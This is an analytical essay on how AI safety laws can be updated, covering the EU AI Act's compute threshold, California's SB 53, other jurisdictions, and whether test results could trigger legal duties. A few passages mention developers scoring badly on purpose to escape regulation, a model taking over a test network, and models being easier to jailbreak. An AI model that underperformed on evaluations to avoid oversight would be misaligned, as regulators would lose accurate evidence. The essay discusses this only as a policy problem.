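A legislature can't rewrite a statute every few months, but it can decide in advance how to revise the details. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American rules that worked this way. They counted a programme as "planned adaptation" only if the government had committed beforehand to reconsider the policy from scratch and made a systematic effort to gather new evidence for the review. Five of the 32 federal initiatives they examined qualified.

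Some of the other agencies had changed their rules without finding out what the rules had achieved. The road-safety agency, by contrast, published a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which a study had led to a change. An AI safety institute is in much the same position if nobody has to act on its reports.

The most developed of the five programmes sets American limits on air pollution. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review the science behind each limit every five years. Research staff first summarise what is known about a pollutant, and outside specialists check the summary. After that, policy officials consider whether to recommend a new limit. For particulate matter (soot, dust and other fine particles), Congress also funded ten years of research to inform the coming reviews.

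The reviews changed what the EPA measured as well as the limit itself. Early rules covered all suspended particles, mainly because people worried about visible smoke. Studies then found that smaller particles were more strongly associated with illness, so the EPA switched to measuring particles under 10 micrometres and later those under 2.5. By the estimates McCray and colleagues cite, clean-air rules produced about three-quarters of the measured benefits of all federal regulation, and particulate control accounted for about 90% of those clean-air benefits.

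The EPA often missed its five-year deadline and began several reviews only after opponents sued, but the deadline was still useful because it gave them grounds to sue. McCray and colleagues thought a longer cycle might be adequate for air pollution. Lawmakers can also use scheduled reviews for AI, but they need a shorter interval, since five years contains almost 17 doublings at METR's rate of one every 3.6 months.

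In all five programmes, the people who assessed the evidence were separate from those who decided whether to change the rule. The agencies had rarely asked for these arrangements, and Congress imposed the air-quality reviews on the EPA. McCray and colleagues saw reasons for the agencies' reluctance. A rule that may soon be softened is hard to enforce, and an agency that keeps reversing itself can look weak or easily swayed by politics. They also suspected that many companies would prefer a poor rule to one that keeps changing.

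### Six ways to leave room in a law

The simplest technique is to write a broad duty into law and leave the details to guidance. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 makes employers protect their staff "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the regulator issues guidance for particular trades and machines. Officials can revise the guidance within weeks or months, while the duty has stayed in force through several generations of machinery. The drawback is that a company may not learn whether it has complied until somebody takes it to court.

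A delegated power lets ministers or an agency change a detail named in the statute. They draft the change, consult on it and adopt it, and the legislature may get a chance to block it. This takes months instead of years. But officials may never use the power, or may use it for something the legislature would not have approved.

A law can also refer to a technical standard, so that specialists write the details. If it refers to the latest version of the standard, a private committee can in effect amend the law. American federal agencies avoid this by adopting one named edition, so they must act again whenever the standard changes. Standards are slow to write, as the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules showed.

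A statute can easily require scheduled reviews, but agencies can easily ignore the requirement. Six of the initiatives that McCray and colleagues excluded were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept its promise. Even a review done on time only produces a report, and someone still has to act on it before the rules change.

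An expiry date is hard to ignore because the law lapses if the legislature does nothing. In 2001 the US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, and it later made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date doesn't ensure a careful review, though, and a deadlocked legislature may let a useful protection lapse by accident.

Finally, a statute can attach a duty to a test result. For example, it might require a developer to strengthen its safeguards once its model completes a certain kind of attack in testing. Nobody has to amend the law when a new model comes out, so the duty can begin on the day of the result. Whether it begins when it should depends on how good the test is.

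### The EU's threshold and who can move it

The EU's AI Act combines most of these techniques. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists four extra duties that the act places on developers of the most capable models: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping it secure. The act describes these duties broadly and leaves the details to a code of practice.

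The code is much more specific. For example, a company that signs it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It must also use outside evaluators, unless the model resembles one already considered safe enough or the company can't find suitable experts. Officials can have the code revised without amending the act. But the code is voluntary, and Meta decided in 2025 not to sign it. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it obeys the act.

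Whether a developer has these duties depends mainly on a computing threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, officials presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations on decimal numbers. *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses the threshold, or after it becomes clear that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception.

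The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria, which include results on benchmarks and evaluations, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, and how many people and businesses use it. The Commission could therefore designate a small model that had an alarming test result.

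The Commission changes the threshold itself by adopting a "delegated act". The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XI* sets out the procedure. The Commission first consults experts chosen by the member states, then adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit. Either can block the act within three months or extend that period by another three. The act takes effect sooner if both say they won't object.

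The Commission usually also publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. With this step, a new threshold would take four to seven months from the first draft, about as long as open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones at hacking. The Commission's power to change the threshold lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also withdraw it at any time.

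So far the Commission has not used this power to change the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised an internal note from February that made a review of the threshold a priority for the year, but gave less priority to the criteria for systemic risk. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and the Commission had not committed to one. The official text of July 2026 still had the original threshold, and there was no public sign of a change by early December.

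The full legislature moved faster. The Commission proposed a package of amendments to the AI Act on 19 November 2025, and the package entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties it postponed would have applied. The same law bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* (2026). Eight months is quick for a European statute, probably because many governments and companies wanted the postponement and everyone knew the deadline. The threshold in Article 51 has no such deadline. The Commission must update it "when necessary", and the yearly reviews in the European Commission's *Article 112* cover only the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses.

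The act does provide an independent source of pressure. A scientific panel of 60 experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) specifies that a simple majority of the panel's members must agree. This matches the division of roles that McCray and colleagues found in America, where scientists judge the evidence and officials decide what to do.

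The European Commission's *Article 90*, however, allows but does not require the Commission to use its powers after an alert, and it sets no deadline for a reply. The panel is also new. Its members took office in June 2026 and first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. They had contributed questions to the AI Office's inquiries about the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Commission's account mentions no alert.

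### How a fixed threshold drifts

A computing threshold becomes outdated because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If training efficiency doubles every *e* months, a model that once needed *C* operations needs, after *t* months,

C / 2^(t/e)

In 2020 OpenAI researchers estimated that the computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a given level of performance halved every 16 months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train could be matched three years later with about 2.1 × 10^25, and a law with a threshold of 10^26 would not cover the newer model. After about four and a half years, a model with the same ability would also fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

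More recent estimates of the rate are higher and much less certain. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, cites a range of threefold to 60-fold a year.

| Efficiency gain | Operations needed after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold a year (doubling every 16 months) | 5.9 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold a year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
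| 60-fold a year | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The last row is hard to believe as a three-year forecast, but even the middle row would take a model from California's threshold to well below Europe's in that time.

People disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. *The Closing Window* argues for lowering it, because developers could otherwise train dangerous models without crossing it. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, told Euronews (2025) that the EU should raise its "outdated" threshold. Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months, many of them not close to the frontier.

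Each side is right about a different aim. If a law is meant to cover every model that could help somebody build a weapon, its threshold must fall over time, because training such a model takes less and less computing. If it is meant to cover only the few most advanced models of the day, the threshold must rise as companies spend more on training. The AI Act leans towards the second aim, because its recitals define high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". But the Act regulates those models because they may be dangerous, and they don't become less dangerous when a better model appears. The Commission will have to decide which aim matters more before it changes the threshold.

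The amount of computing used in training also measures only part of what makes a model capable. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing thresholds and finds that none attaches a duty to inference, the computing a model uses when somebody runs it. A criminal who lets a model work ten times as long on an attack adds nothing to its training total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that developers can teach a small model to imitate a large one, and that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used for the original training. Fine-tuning therefore rarely pushes a model over a threshold, even if it changes what the model will do.

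Computing still has two practical advantages, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) relies on in arguing for thresholds of this kind. Anyone with the records can count it objectively, and developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. The paper acknowledges that new methods would soon make any fixed number outdated, and recommends that regulators be able to revise it quickly.

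### Thresholds based on what a model can do

Lawmakers could avoid the drift by basing the threshold on capability. The AI Act formally does this already, since its legal condition is high-impact capability and the computing figure only creates a presumption that a model meets it. In practice, officials rely on the presumption because everybody can apply it.

Someone has to choose the test that determines whether a model has reached a capability threshold. If the statute names the test, models will outgrow it, as they outgrew AISI's Zero Energy network the first time it was used. A statute that requires only "appropriate" tests lets the regulator keep them current, but a company that dislikes a result can then dispute the choice of test.

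Drafters also have to specify how to treat uncertain results. Suppose a duty applies to models that succeed at a certain attack more than half the time. GPT-6.2 Astra, with its perfect record on Zero Energy, would clearly be covered. But the confidence interval for a model that succeeds at 10 of 20 tasks is 30% to 70%, so whether the duty applies depends on whether the law uses the lower or upper end of the interval.

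Using the lower end of the interval protects companies from bad luck in a small test. Using the upper end is more cautious, but with so few runs it can cover models that never succeeded at the task. If the legal limit were 25%, the law would still cover a model that failed all ten runs, because its interval reaches 28%. A legislature could reasonably use the lower end for expensive duties and the upper end for cheap ones, such as a duty to submit to further tests.

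A capability threshold would also give companies a reason to score badly on tests. If a poor score spares a developer from regulation, its staff have little incentive to spend two weeks improving the tools around the model before they test it. The threshold therefore works best when someone other than the developer runs the test, or when the law sets a minimum effort for testing.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, describes useful thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. One such compromise would use the amount of computing to decide which models must undergo tests, and the test results to decide which of those are subject to further duties. *Beyond Training* also describes computing as a useful first screen. This design would miss a model trained with little computing that had an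 unusual ability, so it needs something like the Commission's power to designate individual models.

### California's yearly recommendations

California left most of the detail to companies. SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and it places additional duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, these larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. All covered developers must publish a report before they release a frontier model, summarizing their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluator.

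The framework can change faster than anything else in the law. A company can rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes any significant change and the reasons for it within 30 days. If the company breaks its framework, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The weakness is that a company whose framework promises little has few commitments it could be penalized for breaking.

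The state also collects its own evidence by requiring developers to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, the office must publish a yearly summary without companies' names from January 2027. This would give legislators better evidence than press reports.

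The definitions are harder to change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update them, but only the legislature can adopt its recommendations. According to the California Assembly's analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, but legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns.

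If the department recommends a lower threshold on 1 January 2027, the change would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, even if the legislature agrees to it in its first session. An urgent bill can take effect at once, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house. Without one, the law would not cover a model below the old threshold during that year, whatever testers found. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave DeepSeek's models as an example. They fell below the threshold, although CAISI's tests found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American models.

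California has adopted only part of planned adaptation as McCray and colleagues define it. It has set up ways to produce evidence and scheduled reviews, but has left any changes to ordinary politics. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report of November 2026 (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), defends the general approach. It argues that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state should let them design their own practices, require them to disclose the evidence, and give government bodies the means to check it.

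The report acknowledges that California needs to improve its checking, with a stronger supply of evaluators and enough information about serious incidents. The state also needs a plan for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make every interval in the law too long. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, but its conclusions are not especially convenient for either company.

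### New York, Illinois and South Korea

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act shows how a narrow technical description can make a law outdated before it takes effect. CSIS explains that an earlier version mentioned distilled models, which are trained to imitate larger ones, probably because of concern about DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. But a developer could make a small, dangerous model by another method, and the bill would not have covered it. Legislators dropped the reference, and the final version uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law.

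Illinois kept a duty to use outside evaluators, which California and New York both dropped. Good evaluators can adopt new methods each year without a change to the law's text, so the duty can stay current to some extent. If the evaluators are poor, the checks would be out of date but still appear rigorous.

In South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, the National Assembly left the computing threshold for safety duties to a presidential decree. The government set it at 10^26 operations and can change it without a new statute.

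| Jurisdiction | What can change | Who changes it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The 10^25 threshold | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Usually three to six months after adoption |
| EU | Whether a particular model counts as a systemic risk | Commission | No deadline |
| California | Definitions, including the 10^26 threshold | Legislature, after a yearly recommendation | About a year |
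| New York | Computing and revenue thresholds in the act | Legislature and governor | As long as a new bill takes |
| Illinois | The statutory duty to use outside evaluators | Legislature and governor | As long as a new bill takes |
| South Korea | The 10^26 threshold | Government, by decree | A few months, normally with 40 days' public notice |

South Korea's threshold is probably the easiest to change, and its legislature has the least control over the result. The difference between the thresholds in Europe and the American states matters in practice because a tenfold change can decide whether a law covers a handful of models or several times as many. In May 2026, Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 operations and around 15 more between 10^25 and 10^26, according to CSIS. The true numbers are probably higher, since developers rarely publish their totals.

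### Bills in London and Washington

Britain has the best-known testing institute, AISI, but no frontier AI statute. The Labour government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models. Until it does, ministers have no statutory threshold to update. AISI can change its tests at any time, but the results have no legal consequences.

The US Congress had not passed a general law on frontier models by early December 2026. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a light national law that would override them.

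Bills such as the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so supporters would have to reintroduce them. The next Congress may be more receptive. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Democrats won both chambers in November, helped by voters' concerns about AI and data centres. President Trump can still veto what Congress passes. If Congress overrides the state laws, the updating procedure it chooses will matter more than California's, because no state could correct an outdated national threshold.

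### The limits on delegated power

Officials who can change a law quickly can also change it in ways that legislators never approved. The EU's treaties therefore let legislators delegate the power to change only "non-essential" parts of a law, and require them to define the aim, content, scope and duration of that power. Updating a threshold to reflect better training methods would count as a non-essential change. If the Commission raised the threshold so high that no model met it, a court would probably conclude that the Commission had repealed part of the act without permission.

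American courts ask whether Congress gave the agency an intelligible principle to follow. In 2001 the Supreme Court rejected a claim that the EPA had too much freedom to set limits on particulates and ozone, because Congress had told it to protect public health with a margin of safety. A statute that told an agency to set thresholds for models that could cause mass casualties would have a good chance of passing the same test. But since 2024 courts have no longer accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute just because it is reasonable, so Congress would have to state plainly that the agency may change who is covered.

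Congress couldn't copy the EU's objection procedure either. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that one chamber can't cancel an agency's decision by itself. Congress can overturn a rule only if both chambers pass a resolution and either the president signs it or they override a veto. A president who supports the rule can therefore make it harder to overturn by vetoing the resolution.

Judges can also examine the science. In 2020 the Commission used a delegated act to classify some forms of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected cause of cancer when inhaled. The EU's General Court annulled the classification in 2022 because officials had made a serious error in judging the reliability of a key study. Someone could make the same argument about an AI test with 12 runs and a faulty network. The titanium dioxide case took more than two years, and an AI model would have been replaced many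 times in that period.

Consultation is also slow, but it can reveal mistakes that would otherwise have to be found in court. Outsiders may know that a test is easy to cheat, or that a new threshold would accidentally cover a university's research model. The delay does less harm if the authority can meanwhile use an existing power to act against an individual dangerous model, as the Commission can by designating it.

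Companies also need to know what the law will require when they begin training, which may be many months before release. If officials lower the threshold halfway through, a developer could face duties it had not planned for. Legislators can reduce this problem by applying a new threshold only to models released after a set date. This is easier on companies, but it leaves older models outside the rule for as long as anybody uses them. The AI Act also keeps designations stable by requiring a company to wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider one, and to give new reasons when it does.

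### Firm law, evidence first, or narrow law

Those who want firmer law think there is already enough evidence. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three European non-profits, joined members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell in an open letter that Uuk summarised in November. They urged the EU to enforce its rules fully, if necessary by withdrawing models from the market. They also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves, including how much computing they used, and asked for the capacity to check those reports.

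The strongest part of the letter is its request for checking, which would improve any of these laws. If a company misreports its training total, even a well-designed process for updating the threshold won't help. The case for using the harshest measures soon is harder to judge from outside, because the Commission was still collecting facts about the incidents.

*Trust but Verify* represents the evidence-first position. It presents a disclosure law as a way to ease the evidence dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. This is a convincing reason to start with reporting duties, which are useful under almost any forecast, but a less convincing reason to stop there. California's legislature removed compulsory audits from SB 53 before it had seen any reports, and the act doesn't specify how much evidence would bring them back.

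Supporters of narrow law worry more about the burden on developers. CCIA wants fewer models in the EU's top tier, and the White House wants one light national law instead of many state ones. They can cite American states, where CSIS finds that the most demanding bills failed and the modest ones became law. That is good evidence of what can pass, but not of what would keep people safe. CSIS itself cites an index in which only three of seven leading companies reported substantial testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism.

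A law can also be narrow by prohibiting a particular harm, as the EU does with AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Such a ban will not become outdated as training improves, but it does much less about a harm so large that punishing someone afterwards would achieve little.

Few people in the three groups object to incident reports or protection for whistleblowers. They disagree mostly about when the government may delay or withdraw a model. A legislature could make the rules on reporting and whistleblowers permanent and give the power to delay or withdraw models an expiry date, so that opponents know they will get another vote.

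### Can a test result trigger a legal duty?

Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, slightly below the EU's threshold, and sells it in Europe. AISI tests the model and finds that it breaks into a realistic company network in 12 of 12 runs, without cheating. Could that finding give the company new legal duties?

AISI's finding would have no direct force, because AISI is a foreign body with no role under the AI Act. The company might already have a duty to notify the Commission, since a model can have high-impact capabilities without crossing the computing threshold. The company would probably deny this, and its lawyers could argue that the act's standard is how a model compares overall with the most advanced ones, and that one hacking test is weak evidence of its other abilities.

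The scientific panel could then take up the matter. If all 60 seats were filled, 31 members would have to support an alert, which would set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The AI Office would inform the board of member states and could ask the company for documents and test the model itself, under powers it has had since 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

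If the results were confirmed, the Commission could designate the model. The criteria in the annex include evaluations and autonomy, but the decision must be based on an overall assessment, so officials would need more than the network test. Once the model was designated, the company would have the four duties for systemic-risk models. It could challenge the decision in court, or ask for a reassessment after six months.

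In Europe, a test result can therefore lead to a legal duty, but only through an official decision. The act sets no deadline for most of these steps. If the panel took two weeks, the AI Office eight and the Commission four, the process would last just over three months, and the company might have released a successor to the model by then. In California, the same finding would not change who the law covers until the legislature passed a new bill.

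A legislature could shorten the process by writing the consequence of a test result into the statute. A British act might provide that once AISI certifies that a model has completed an attack on a defined kind of network without human help, the developer has 14 days to give a regulator a plan for preventing misuse. Parliament would choose the duty, and AISI would only establish the fact that triggers it. The developer would see the evidence, have a few days to reply, and could appeal to a tribunal. Because the duty is light, a mistaken certificate would only create some paperwork for the company. An automatic duty to withdraw the model would be much harder to defend, and the company ought to have a hearing first unless the danger was immediate.

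Zero Energy would have been an awkward first case for such an act, because OpenAI's lawyers would have raised the set-up mistake that gave its models too much access. AISI would have had to repeat the test or certify only the narrower finding that the models could take over the network once they had a foothold inside it.
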